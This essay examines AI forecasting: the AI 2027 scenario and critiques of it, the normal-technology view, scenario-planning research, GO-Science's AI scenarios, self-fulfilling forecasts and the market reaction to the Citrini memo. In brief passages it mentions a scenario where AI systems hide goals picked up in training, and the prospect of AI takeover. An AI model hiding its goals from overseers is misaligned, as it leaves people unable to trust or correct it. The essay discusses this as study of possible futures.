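Marcus's criticism of the prose in *AI 2027* also applies to one of its graphs, which looked like the output of the timelines model. The graph appeared in a box explaining why the team expected a superhuman coder in early 2027. It plotted METR's measurements as points, with a curve rising through them to that milestone in March 2027. According to the caption, each doubling was 15% easier than the last.

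titotal pointed out that the model had not produced the curve. The team had drawn it separately, as a simplified illustration that would reach the milestone in the right month. Lifland had planned to replace it with a real trajectory but ran out of time. Months after the critique, the team found that the curve did not match its own caption either. The code had made each doubling of the *logarithm* of the time horizon 15% easier. When the team compared the curve with simulations that reach a superhuman coder in March 2027, it lay at the edge of the range, with much higher time horizons in 2025 than the typical run.

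Alexander and Kokotajlo had used the graph to present new results from OpenAI's models. Alexander wrote that the results matched the faster curve the team had predicted. Kokotajlo was more careful, saying that it was "way too early to call" but that the new data seemed consistent with the prediction.

In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, the team apologised and argued that it had understated its case. The drawn curve was higher in 2025 than the model's typical run, so results that matched the drawing were ahead of the model. The arithmetic is right, and the results were some evidence for fast progress. But the curve was an illustration, and people who saw those posts thought a forecast had passed a test.

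The team has since revised the graph and the text around it. It pointed out that the front page had always called the scenario a best guess "informed by" trends and other evidence. The timelines supplement had no such warning until December 2025, when the team added a notice that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". The team also replied that *AI 2027* had gone viral, not the timelines model. That is probably true, and it supports Marcus's argument. Most people read the story knowing only that there was research behind it, so flaws in the research could not affect how convincing they found it.

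The exchange also supports the team's argument for publishing claims that others can check. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Zvi Mowshowitz praised titotal for sharing code and letting the team comment before publication, and praised the team for listening. He thought that the way to get criticism this good was to post a wrong answer at length. By the end of 2025 the team had replaced the whole model. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the median date for full automation of coding 3–5 years later than the April 2025 model had, mostly because it better modelled how AI speeds up AI research. In 2026 the team added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers, partly because the shape of the curve matters much less for that measure than for time horizons.

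The team still did not think people should ignore such models. Lifland argued that anyone who enrols in law school without thinking about AGI has in effect assumed that it is far away. He would rather use a flawed model plus intuition than intuition alone. He agreed in general with titotal's advice to find plans that work under extreme uncertainty, but doubted that anyone could follow it without some idea of the odds.

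### AI as normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have tried to show what such plans would look like for governments. Their paper, *AI as Normal Technology*, came out in April 2025, the same month as *AI 2027*. By "normal" they mean that AI will change the world only as fast as people and institutions can put it to use, which they expect to take decades. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word doesn't mean unimportant.

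Narayanan, in slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, divides AI's path from research to everyday use into stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into a product, such as a code editor with AI built in. Early users try it, perhaps by making simple apps for themselves. Much later, people change how they live and work, for example by coming to expect software made for one person. He sees a big gap between models and products, and warns that tests of a model don't show whether a product is useful. If he is right, even a perfect forecast of METR's time horizons would cover only the first stage.

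Factory owners similarly gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they had redesigned their buildings and the work inside them, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to be adopted most slowly where mistakes are most dangerous, because hospitals and regulators will want proof that it is safe.

They recommend a policy of resilience, which means strengthening society's ability to cope with whatever AI does, including things nobody foresaw. Better defences against hacking, for example, would be worth having whether a superhuman coder arrived in 2027 or 2047. They write, in a passage quoted in Kalish's *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, that they do not find it "necessary or useful" to imagine the world further ahead than they have. According to Kalish, they reject the idea that a sudden take-off will produce superintelligence within a few years,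 but not necessarily superintelligence itself.

The AI Futures Project accepts that hospitals and offices may be slow to change, but thinks this will eventually stop mattering. In *AI 2027*, the intelligence explosion happens inside one company, before most people have used the systems involved. The project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will begin improving itself within 2–10 years, and that the resulting models will make all such limits "moot". The two sides disagree most about whether AI research can advance rapidly without the rest of the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor think innovation and everyday use drive each other, so slow adoption also delays the next round of invention. If AI can do the research by itself in a data centre, slow adoption elsewhere will do little to delay it.

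Members of the two groups debated each other several times in 2025, Kokotajlo with both Narayanan and Kapoor, and Lifland with Kapoor. In September, Narayanan and Kapoor explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* why a "middle ground" between the two pictures is hard to find, and why people committed to one have trouble understanding the other. But two months later they wrote an article with Lifland, Larsen and Kokotajlo, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk. Neither side had changed its view of how fast AI would transform the world, but they agreed on two measures that don't depend on when a superhuman coder arrives: companies should be more open about their systems, and governments should become better at tracking the industry's activities.

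## The case for several futures without a single date

The two measures that both groups endorsed in Asterisk make sense whether AI advances quickly or slowly. Scenario planners look for such measures by writing several contrasting futures, treating them all as possible, and asking which plans would work in every one.

Herman Kahn made the word "scenario" popular among strategists in the 1950s at RAND, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force. He wrote out ways a nuclear war might begin and continue, because he thought officers who refused to picture one could not plan for it. Pierre Wack took the practice into business at Royal Dutch Shell. In the early 1970s his team showed managers one future in which oil stayed cheap and another in which the producing countries held back supply and the price jumped. The price did jump in 1973, and Shell coped well. By 1981, 38% of Fortune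 1000 companies said they used scenarios (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014, *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*).

One company's success in one crisis is weak evidence that a method works. Paul Schoemaker, whose *Multiple scenario development* (1993) helped make scenario planning an academic subject, later called the evidence for its usefulness "anecdotal".

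### Crossing two uncertainties

Schoemaker separated trends, which belong in every scenario, from uncertainties, which should differ between scenarios. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025) set out the usual method in eight stages in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*. Suppose a regional government uses this method to decide how to support its office workers until 2032.

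The planners first agree on that question. They then list the forces that bear on it, such as the price of chips, employment law and the quality of free AI models. They draw arrows from causes to effects and group the forces into clusters, each of which leads to one outcome. For each cluster, they describe the two most extreme outcomes they find plausible. They rank the clusters by how uncertain and important they are, and keep the top two. In this example, those are how much office work AI can do unsupervised and how many companies sell such AI. Combining their extreme outcomes gives four futures, and the planners make notes on each before writing it up as a story.

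| | AI does a tenth of office work | AI does most office work |
|---|---|---|
| **Three foreign suppliers** | *Dear assistant*: few jobs go, but licence fees rise every year | *Rented workforce*: mass layoffs, and the savings leave the region as fees |
| **Dozens of suppliers** | *Cheap tools*: small firms gain most, and some clerks lose their jobs | *Everyone's rival*: mass layoffs, but former clerks can start firms with the same cheap AI |

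The government has three plans to test. A ten-year contract with one supplier would protect it from rising fees in the top row, but would lock it into the old price in the bottom row while everyone else paid less. A college for AI supervisors would help in the left-hand column, but in the right-hand column its graduates would have little to supervise. Wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who have to take a worse job, costs little on the left and does the most good on the right. It works best across the grid, but in *Rented workforce* tax receipts fall just as claims peak, so the region would need to have built up a reserve beforehand.

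The government has learned this without deciding which future is likeliest or in what year the layoffs would start.

### Why planners withhold the odds

Planners in this tradition usually refuse to say how likely each scenario is. They argue that probabilities rest on past experience and present knowledge, which are poor guides to events without precedent. They also fear that managers who saw "60%" beside one future would prepare only for that one. So they ask whether a future is plausible, a looser test meant to let in stranger possibilities.

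Derbyshire and colleagues tested how the wording of a question affects the range of futures people consider. They recruited 264 graduates online, showed them diagrams of what drives British house prices and Covid deaths, and gave them the current figures. Each person then named a high and a low future value, with some asked for "probable" values, some for "plausible" ones and some for "surprising" ones. For the median house price, then £264,244, the gap between high and low averaged roughly £76,000 for "probable", £91,000 for "plausible" and £193,000 for "surprising". The difference between "probable" and "plausible" was barely statistically significant for house prices and not significant for Covid deaths.

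The participants were not experts on either subject, and they spent about twenty minutes on work that takes real planners days. Still, people asked for plausible futures seem to discard most of what they consider improbable. If so, planners' probability estimates still influence which scenarios they choose, but nobody can inspect those estimates.

### Official scenarios for AI

The British Government Office for Science (GO-Science) used a larger version of this method in 2023. It chose five uncertainties about AI, with two extremes for each, which gave 32 combinations. It discarded the implausible and self-contradictory ones, which left 13, and experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative. That first set, the *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, is now mainly of historical interest. GO-Science says it published the report in April 2025, the same month *AI 2027* came out.

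GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (June 2026) updated the set and added job losses as a sixth uncertainty. In "Slow Burn", progress slows after 2028 and AI disrupts less than people expected. In "Open Frontier", AI is equally modest, but free models nearly match the best paid ones, which helps both small countries and criminals. In "Augmented Growth", AI can do most of what a remote worker does, people stay involved in most tasks, and the economy booms. In "Transformation Economy", AI of similar ability pushes people out of those tasks, and most of the profits go abroad. In "Take-Off", AI outperforms experts at nearly everything from 2029, the United States and China race each other, and the systems hide goals they picked up in training.

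"Take-Off" has a lot in common with *AI 2027*, but GO-Science says only that the systems could cause severe harm. All five scenarios are set in 2030, and each adds a short outlook to 2040. They leave out anything the British government might do, so that officials can add a policy and consider how well it would work. GO-Science put the likelihood of each scenario outside the report's scope.

The two pairs are the most useful part of the design, because officials can see similar technology leading to quite different economies. The two endings of *AI 2027*, by contrast, share every event up to the committee's vote, so readers can't compare timelines or see what a slower decade would look like.

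The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers a still wider range. More than 100 experts contributed, and 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU nominated advisers (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). Its outlook to 2030 draws on the OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (2026), which judges four paths plausible: progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. In the lowest, AI stays at about today's level. GO-Science's set has no such future, because even a capability score of 1 out of 5 means AI "substantially more capable" than the systems of 2026.

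GO-Science's scenarios read very differently from *AI 2027*. Each covers the same six headings, with a radar chart and no characters, which helps officials compare them but gives journalists little to retell. GO-Science reports that departments across government have used the first set, though it gives no numbers. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) covered the second set for civil servants. *AI 2027* went viral and reached the vice president. The official sets may still have more influence per reader, since their readers write policy, but nobody has measured that.

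### Whether several scenarios make people less sure

Researchers have mostly found that reading several scenarios does not make people less certain, though planners often recommend it as a cure for overconfidence. The planners' reasoning is that someone who has read about both a boom and a slump should be less certain than someone who has read only about the boom.

Schoemaker's own experiment gave the best result for the method. His MBA students estimated figures such as a company's profit margin, with a range around each estimate, and widened their ranges after working with scenarios. But he had no control group, so the students might have widened their ranges just because they thought about the question twice.

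In a 1987 study, Steven Schnaars and Martin Topol asked people to forecast sales from past figures and gave some of them an optimistic, a pessimistic and a middling scenario. The scenarios made people more confident but no more accurate, according to the summary in Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal's *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental* (2019).

Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, gave 186 people no scenario, one or two before asking them to forecast a quantity, such as Chicago's murder rate, over the next fifty years. Reading any scenario raised their confidence, and two conflicting scenarios left them no less confident than one. Kuhn and Sniezek treated uncertainty about the quantity as separate from confidence, and the number and type of scenarios did affect that uncertainty. On this evidence, a planner could hope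 that using several scenarios would improve forecasters' ranges, but not that it would make them less confident.

Goodwin and colleagues gave 68 business students charts of past demand for six phones and tablets and asked for the next week's figure. A third saw only the charts. The others also read a good-news and a bad-news scenario for each product, in mild or strong language. The true expected demand was always 125 units. Students without scenarios missed it by 17 units on average, and those with scenarios by 23 or 24. Almost all the students, with or without scenarios, were badly overconfident.

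The students seem to have picked whichever scenario matched the latest movement in the chart. If demand had just risen, they took the good news as confirmation and discounted the bad news. They still rated the scenarios' usefulness above 4 out of 5. The test put scenarios at a disadvantage, because Goodwin and colleagues had generated the demand at random and the stories contained no real information about it. The task was also very different from planning for 2030. But people often read AI scenarios just after a striking or disappointing new model comes out, and they could respond in the same way.

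A second scenario can even make people's forecasts more extreme. *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* reports two experiments, on product demand and a stock market index, in which people forecast what would happen if a given scenario came true. Those who had also seen the opposite scenario made more extreme forecasts for the given one and were more confident in them.

All these people were forecasting, whereas planners mainly want to make better decisions. Phadnis and colleagues came closer to studying that in three workshops where American transport agencies were choosing real investments for the next thirty years. The experts taking part, who included company executives and government planners, each studied one scenario and then heard how the investments had fared in the others. At a port, 70% of the experts' judgements changed during the exercise, but their average confidence barely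 changed, from 0.811 to 0.814.

The single scenario had a clearer effect. When experts changed their minds about an investment that suited their scenario, 63% of the changes were in its favour, compared with 47% across all investments. The experts' own votes had helped decide which investments suited the scenario, so the result is partly circular. It is still a reason to be careful with a plan made after reading only *AI 2027*.

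At a federal agency, 27 experts chose between funding specific projects and more flexible options, such as setting money aside for a type of infrastructure. The share of recommendations for specific projects fell from 65% to 50% after the experts worked through several scenarios. There was no control group here either, and a day of discussion alone might have caused some of the shift. It is still the best evidence for the tradition, because Wack and his successors wanted managers to keep their options open.

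### Making a set answerable

Forecasters raise a different objection, that a set of scenarios without probabilities can never be proved wrong. The OECD's four paths run from a plateau to rapid acceleration, so hardly any level of progress in 2030 could contradict them. GO-Science says the real future will contain elements of all its scenarios, which makes its set even harder to disprove.

Suppose two forecasters assign probabilities to the OECD's four paths. The first gives each path 25%, while the second gives 70% to continued progress and 10% to each of the rest. A common scoring rule adds up the squared gaps between the probabilities and what happened, so lower is better. If progress continues, the second forecaster scores 0.3² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.12. If it stalls, she scores 1.32. The first scores 0.75 either way. Without probabilities, the OECD's paths would get no score, and the people who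 drew them up would learn nothing about their own judgement.

A set of futures can fail by leaving out a possibility, and readers may not notice the gap. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing Overconfidence* describes a study in which researchers showed hospitality managers a list of possible causes of a problem, with six of the twelve removed. The managers should have moved the probability of the missing causes to "all other", but they moved very little of it. An official who works only from GO-Science's five futures could similarly overlook the possibility that AI stalls.

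Planners need to estimate how likely each scenario is, even if they only want a good plan and don't mind whether a scenario comes true. Suppose the region must forgo £60 million in services to fund the reserve for wage insurance, and the reserve would prevent £200 million of hardship in *Rented workforce* and none in the other futures. The reserve is worth having only if that future has at least a 30% chance. If planners don't estimate that chance, the job falls to a finance official who knows less about AI.

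In *Foreign Affairs* in October 2020, Peter Scoblic, who studies strategic foresight, and Philip Tetlock proposed a way to combine the two traditions. Scoblic thought planners could be as dogmatic as the modellers they criticised. In Mechanical Dolphin's *The Only Winning Move* (2020), he complained that some planners talk as if nothing could be known about the future. Tetlock had found in experiments that breaking a future into many parts can make people overestimate its probability. Their essay, reprinted as Scoblic and Tetlock (2021), *A Better Crystal Ball*, keeps contrasting scenarios but attaches a cluster of short-term questions to each. Forecasters put probabilities on the questions, and the answers give early signs of which future is approaching.

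The region could ask whether, before the end of 2028, any of its ten largest employers will cut its office staff by a fifth within a year. Suppose it gives *Rented workforce* a 25% chance, and puts the chance of such a cut at 60% in that future and 15% in the others. The overall chance of a cut is then 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.15, or about 26%. If a cut happens, the chance of *Rented workforce* rises to 0.15/0.2625, or about 57%. If none happens, it falls to about 14%.

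The region can act before 2028. If good forecasters in 2027 raise their estimated chance of a cut from 26% to 45%, the chance of *Rented workforce* rises to about 33%, which is enough to justify starting the reserve. A question about whether AI will improve on some test would be useless, because the answer would be yes in all four futures.

The 60% and the 15% are still guesses, and the result is only as good as those guesses. But planners can check the forecasts for 2028 on a known date and correct their scenarios while there is still time to build the reserve.

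## Whether such forecasts change what they predict

Publishing a forecast can change the outcome it predicts. Suppose officials in the region announce a 26% chance that one of its ten largest employers will cut a fifth of its office staff. An insurer among the ten might cut jobs sooner because it expects its rivals to do so. A bank might hold back because it knows officials are watching. A forecast is self-fulfilling if people's responses to it make the predicted outcome more likely, and self-defeating if they make it less likely.

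The sociologist Robert Merton introduced the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in a 1948 paper of that name. He imagined a sound bank in 1932 whose customers hear that it is about to fail. No bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once, so when they all come for their money, it does fail. Merton called the opposite case, in which a prediction prevents what it predicts, a "suicidal prophecy".

A forecaster can sometimes allow for how people will react to a forecast. In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that there is often a forecast that stays correct after people have responded to it. Suppose a disaster has a 40% chance if nobody mentions it, and people respond to a forecast by cutting the risk by 6 percentage points for every 10 announced. If the forecaster announces a probability q, the true chance becomes 0.4 − 0.6q.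 Announcing 40% cuts the chance to 16%, which makes the forecast wrong. The only correct forecast is 25%, because 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.25. If the announcement instead attracts people to the dangerous activity and adds 5 points of risk for every 10 announced, the only correct forecast is 80%.

In the first case, a forecaster who cared only about preventing the disaster would announce a probability far above 25%. Kokotajlo and colleagues want *AI 2027* to be accurate but hope it will not come true, and these aims can conflict.

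### The charge that warnings speed up the race

Marcus thinks *AI 2027* is accelerating the race it warns about. He calls such stories "practically marketing materials" for companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, which can raise more money if investors believe that AGI is close. He also thinks a story about a close contest between America and China gives hawks in both countries a reason to back whichever companies are moving fastest. He adds that it encourages short-term measures, such as export controls on chips, when he believes China will catch up anyway, and draws attention away from research into safer kinds of AI.

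The researcher Saffron Huang made a related complaint on X soon after publication. She thought the team had raised the chance of frightening outcomes by making them seem unavoidable and burying the points at which people could still act.

Both of Marcus's routes have precedents. In the late 1950s, American officials forecast that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles. In 1961 it had only a handful, but fear of a "missile gap" had already helped to start an American build-up, which gave Soviet leaders a reason to build more. As for money, Sam Altman wrote in 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has spent two decades warning about superintelligence, had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. Altman said Yudkowsky got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind find funding and was critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was partly teasing, and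 Yudkowsky had mostly written arguments rather than dated stories, but this is first-hand testimony that people can be drawn into building a technology by warnings about it.

The evidence that *AI 2027* itself did this is much thinner. Marcus says only that the effect is "probably" happening, and he names no investor who put in money or official who changed a policy because of it. The race was also well under way before it came out. America had restricted chip exports to China since 2022, and in January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced plans to spend $500 billion on data centres. Investors could already hear from the heads of AI companies that AGI was near.

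Marcus also complained that the scenario never considers working with China. The team has since made a deal with China the centre of Plan A, so this objection no longer applies to its work as a whole.

Kokotajlo and colleagues anticipated the charge that they were trying to make their prediction come true. In a footnote, they wrote that some people mix prediction with recommendation for that purpose, but "we emphatically are not doing this". They hope that what they depict will not happen. On this view, a warning succeeds if it prevents the outcome it describes, so nobody should count a prevented disaster against the people who warned of it.

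That fairly describes their intent, but it doesn't answer Marcus, who accepts that they mean well and objects to the effect. Their intent also makes the forecast harder to score. If there is no AI takeover by 2030, the team might have been wrong, or people might have listened. The same argument followed the year 2000. Governments and companies had spent hundreds of billions of dollars fixing computers that could not handle the new date, and very little broke. Some people concluded that the repairs had worked, while others pointed out that countries that had done much less also had few failures.

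Readers can distinguish a forecast that helped prevent its outcome from one that was simply wrong by looking for the action that prevented the outcome. For example, a laboratory might shut down a model because it resembled Agent-4, or two governments might sign and enforce a treaty. A later date alone doesn't show that a forecast had this effect. When the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates later in 2025, it mainly credited better modelling, not caution by the laboratories.

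### What Vance said about a pause

The best-documented case of a powerful person responding to *AI 2027* is JD Vance's May 2025 interview on Douthat's *New York Times* podcast. Douthat asked him about AI in *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (Douthat, 2025). Kokotajlo had been on the podcast less than a week earlier, in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025).

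Vance was relaxed about jobs. He said that people had expected cash machines to put bank tellers out of work, but that there were now more tellers, doing more productive work. He worried more about teenagers who grow attached to chatbots, and about AI that could break into bank accounts or disrupt communications in space. Then he said, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on."

Douthat asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, and mentioned the arms race. Vance said he didn't know, and that if America paused and China did not, Americans might find themselves "enslaved" to AI that China controlled. He also said the American government was not equipped to give full moral leadership on AI, and that he hoped the Pope would.

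Some readers took this as proof that the scenario had backfired, because the vice president had read a warning about losing control of AI and, when asked about a pause, talked about losing to China. Washington had treated new technologies as a contest with China for a decade, so others were delighted that he raised the obvious practical difficulty with a pause rather than dismissing the idea.

The interview doesn't show which of them is right, because nobody asked Vance the same question before he read the paper. The nearest comparison is his speech at a summit in Paris in February 2025, two months before *AI 2027* came out, when he said he had come to talk about AI opportunity and not AI safety. "I don't know" is softer than that, but the setting might explain the difference by itself, since he was addressing foreign governments in Paris and talking to a fellow Catholic in Rome just after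 meeting the Pope. Douthat also brought the arms race into the question himself.

Vance's worry about China is a reasonable response to the story, since China keeps going in both endings. When the committee votes to slow down, America survives partly because OpenBrain starts with a lead and then absorbs most of its rivals' computing power. A reader could conclude, as the team intended, that America must be willing to stop at the critical moment, but could also conclude that it must first get far enough ahead to stop safely, which is a reason to race now.

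### The memo from 2028

Vance's bank teller example also appears in Citrini's memo. Its narrator says the argument from cash machines was convincing because it had been right for two centuries, but that every new job had needed a human to do it. In the memo's 2028, AI can do most of the new jobs too.

Citrini's founder, James van Geelen, was the top finance writer on the newsletter platform Substack and claimed that his portfolio had gained more than 200% since May 2023, according to Fortune (2026). Shah, an investor, supplied the question behind the memo, which was whether AI's success could be bad for the economy.

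The trouble in Citrini's memo begins with office software. Coding tools improve so much in late 2025 that companies can threaten to write their own programs. A salesperson who expected to raise a client's price by 5% has to give a 30% discount. ServiceNow, which charges per user, loses 15% of its licences at clients that cut 15% of their staff. It then lays off 15% of its own staff and spends the savings on AI.

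Other threatened companies do the same. A typical firm cuts its annual spending on employees from $100 million to $70 million and raises its spending on AI from $5 million to $20 million. Its AI budget quadruples, but its combined spending on the two falls by 14%. This explains why a weakening economy does not slow the purchase of AI, although it would slow most other investment.

In the scenario, AI shopping assistants are comparing every price by early 2027. They switch from DoorDash to whichever delivery app is cheapest and use digital currencies to avoid card fees of 2–3%. Professionals who lose their jobs take worse ones, and a product manager who earned $180,000 now makes $45,000 driving for Uber. The best-paid tenth of Americans do more than half of the country's consumer spending, so businesses everywhere lose customers. The economy is in recession by the second quarter.

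The losses then spread through debt. Software companies default on private loans, many of which life insurers hold, and markets crash in November 2027. By June 2028, San Francisco house prices have fallen 11% in a year, and people with excellent credit records are struggling with their mortgages. Unemployment is 10.2%, and the S&P 500 is 38% below its October 2026 peak. If the mortgage market breaks down as well, the narrator expects the fall in stocks to rival the 57% drop of the 2008 financial crisis.

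Citrini had labelled all this a scenario, not a prediction, and ended by reminding readers that it was February 2026, stocks were near their highs and none of these loops had begun. It was certain that some of the events would not happen. But it also told investors that they still had time to check how much of their portfolios depended on assumptions that "won't survive the decade". The memo was therefore not neutral despite its label, since an investor who believed the disclaimer could still decide to sell.

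### What moved on 23 February 2026

Citrini published the memo on Sunday 22 February. It had more than 22 million views on X, according to UNIAN's *Нейромережі ведуть до краху*, a Ukrainian news report. Linas, in *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis*, put the number of readers at 16 million, though views on X don't show how many people read the 7,000-word memo. Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against American mortgages before 2008, shared it with the comment "And you think I'm bearish."

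On Monday the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 822 points, or 1.7%, its largest one-day fall in about a month. The S&P 500 fell 1.0% and the Nasdaq 1.1%, according to NBC Palm Springs (2026). TheStreet Pro's *Global Intelligence Crisis Takes the Market Down* called the memo the "primary reason" for the selling. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested more cautiously that this might be the first dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction". FXStreet's *The Citrini report* described the memo as more of a trigger, because so many investors had bet on AI that any credible bad story could have made them sell.

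Investors had plenty of other news to react to. The Supreme Court had struck down many of Donald Trump's tariffs on Friday. PBS's *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs* (2026) reported that he announced a new 10% tariff the same day and raised it to 15% on Saturday. The European Parliament then stopped ratifying its trade deal with the United States, according to Trading Economics' *Wall Street Slumps on AI Angst and Tariff Turmoil* (2026). Anthropic had also announced that its model Claude could help modernise programs written in COBOL, an old language that many banks still run on IBM machines.

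The individual companies are more informative than the indexes. The DoorDash figure below comes from UNIAN, and the others come from the market commentary *Stock Market Update*.

| Company | Fall on 23 February | What happens to it in the memo | Other news that market reports cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 13.1% | It does not appear | Anthropic's COBOL tool |
| KKR | 8.9% | Its shares fall as private loans go bad | A rival, Blue Owl, had limited withdrawals |
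| Capital One | 8.8% | It loses card fees | None |
| American Express | 7.2% | It loses card fees and well-paid customers | None |
| DoorDash | At least 6% | It loses customers to cheaper apps | None |

Shares in IBM, which the memo never mentions, fell for a separate reason, and their fall distorts the headline figure. The Dow adds up the share prices of 30 companies, so a one-dollar fall in any of them lowers the index by about six points. IBM's shares fell by $33.78, which took roughly 200 points off the Dow, or about a quarter of its 800-point fall.

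The falls in the shares of American Express, Capital One and DoorDash are the best evidence that the memo mattered. A tariff seems unlikely to hurt a food-delivery app so badly, and *Stock Market Update* attributed the card companies' fall to fears that AI would reduce spending by high earners, which is Citrini's argument. Chip-heavy indexes in Korea and Taiwan rose to record highs, and both economies also prosper in the memo.

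Economists usually measure such effects with an event study. They estimate how a company's shares normally move with the market, then subtract that expected move from the actual one. If American Express normally falls 1.2% when the S&P 500 falls 1%, the market accounts for about 1.2 points of its 7.2% fall, leaving 6. But those 6 points include the effect of everything else investors learned about the company that day. A stricter test would compare minute-by-minute share prices for DoorDash and similar companies that Citrini left out, as the memo spread.

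The timing makes it harder to argue that the memo caused most of the fall in prices. The memo had been online since the day before, but Sosnick (2026), writing for the broker Interactive Brokers during the session, noted with surprise that the S&P 500 had opened roughly flat and briefly risen. Perhaps many traders read the memo only after others had shared it, or looked for an explanation once prices were falling.

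The market had also fallen further on the same fear before the memo came out. Choe (2026), in *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again*, reported that the S&P 500 fell 1.6% on 12 February, ten days before Citrini published its memo, as investors sold companies that AI might harm. The memo probably caused much of the fall in the companies it singled out but only a modest part of the fall in the market. Big American technology stocks rose again on Tuesday, though not to their level of the previous Friday.

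### Martians on the radio

In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, Krugman compared the episode to Orson Welles's radio play of "The War of the Worlds" on 30 October 1938, which imitated news bulletins about a Martian landing. By his account, thousands of Americans panicked, fleeing their homes and packing churches. He thought they were ready to believe bad news because the economy had just relapsed and war was approaching in Europe. Investors in 2026 were also nervous, about tariffs and a possible American attack on Iran, so fiction with no new facts could frighten them.

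Historians doubt that the panic of 1938 was nearly that large. Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow argued in *Slate* in 2013 that newspapers had largely invented it. Newspapers had been losing advertising to radio, which gave them a motive to make radio look irresponsible. A ratings company telephoned 5,000 households that evening, and only about 2% said they were listening to Welles. The psychologist Hadley Cantril estimated in 1940 that 6 million people had heard the play and that more than a million of them had felt frightened, but he relied partly on a survey taken weeks later, after people had seen the headlines. A. Brad Schwartz, who read nearly 2,000 letters from listeners for his book *Broadcast Hysteria* (2015), found real fear but little evidence that people had fled in large numbers.

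In 1938, journalists turned scattered incidents into reports of a national panic because a panic made a better story. Market reporters have a similar incentive. They have to explain every large fall by the evening, and "fiction sinks Wall Street" is a better story than a change in a temporary tariff. Krugman wrote only that the memo "may have played a role".

Welles's frightened listeners mistook a play for the news, whereas Wall Street traders knew the memo was set in a future 2028. A trader who thought the memo was nonsense could still sell DoorDash if she expected others to sell it. Similarly, in Merton's example of a bank run, even a customer who knows the bank is sound should join the queue once it is long enough.

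### Whether the memo could come true by being believed

Economists mostly rejected the scenario. Krugman accepted that AI might destroy whole industries but saw no reason for total spending to fall, because people who pay less for some things have more money left for others. He allowed an exception if the losers owed so much that they cut spending by more than the winners increased theirs, but he saw no evidence of that. The second half of the memo, with its defaulting software firms and mortgages, is an attempt to describe that exception. The disagreement therefore depends on how much debt the losers have and how quickly their incomes fall.

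Frank Flight of Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a longer rebuttal that week. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports his argument that demand would collapse as Citrini describes only if wages collapsed and the owners of AI spent almost none of their profits. Flight also argued that replacing office workers on this scale would take far more computing power, which would push up its price. Companies would have no reason to replace workers with AI systems that cost more, a limit that the memo leaves out.

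His evidence on jobs was weaker. He pointed out that advertisements for software engineers were up 11% on the year before, but the memo has them collapsing only at the end of 2026, so a healthy market in February does not contradict it. The *Financial Times* columnist Robert Armstrong, who was also sceptical, raised a milder version of Citrini's worry, that workers could lose out for a long time without any crash. In Britain during the early Industrial Revolution, output per person grew for decades while wages stagnated, which economists call Engels' pause.

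Even a mistaken scenario could help cause some of the events it describes. In the memo, boards cut staff and buy AI after their companies' share prices fall by 40–60%. If enough investors sold because they believed the memo, real boards would come under the same pressure, though one Monday's losses are far from a fall of that size. The memo could also make the crisis it predicts less likely. Lenders who read about software companies defaulting in 2027 might lend less to such companies in 2026, leaving fewer bad loans to cause a crisis.

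One reader described a more direct route in the comments under the memo. The reader claimed to work in the cloud and AI division of a very large technology company, and thought Citrini greatly overestimated what AI could do in software engineering. But the reader found the story of the 30% discount persuasive, because a customer who threatens to build its own software only has to convince the salesperson that it is serious. If the supplier then cuts its price, it loses the revenue even if the customer could never have made the software work.

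## How detail affects a story's probability and its plausibility

A detail like the 30% discount in Citrini's memo can make a story easier to believe, but it also gives the story one more way to be wrong. Citrini's full sequence of discounts, layoffs, defaults and falling house prices cannot be more probable than a fall in house prices alone, which could also happen for other reasons.

### Multiplying the steps

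According to the conjunction rule, the probability that two events both happen is never higher than the probability of either event, whether or not one causes the other.

The rule only sets a ceiling. To find the actual probability of a story with n steps, a forecaster needs the chain rule:

P(all n steps) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × … × P(step n, given all the earlier steps).

If the steps are independent, so that one happening does not change the probability of another, the forecaster can multiply their unconditional probabilities.

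Marcus called *AI 2027* "a house of improbable longshots" and thought a serious analysis would have put a probability on each one, such as making AI agents reliable or inventing neuralese. He supposed that the story needed eight independent longshots, each with a 5% chance. The chance of all eight happening would then be 0.05⁸, or about 4 in 100 billion, which he considered far lower than his chance of being hit by an asteroid.

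| Chance of each step, given the earlier ones | Eight steps | Twenty steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 in 100 billion | effectively zero |
| 50% | 0.4% | 1 in a million |
| 80% | 17% | 1% |
| 90% | 43% | 12% |
| 95% | 66% | 36% |

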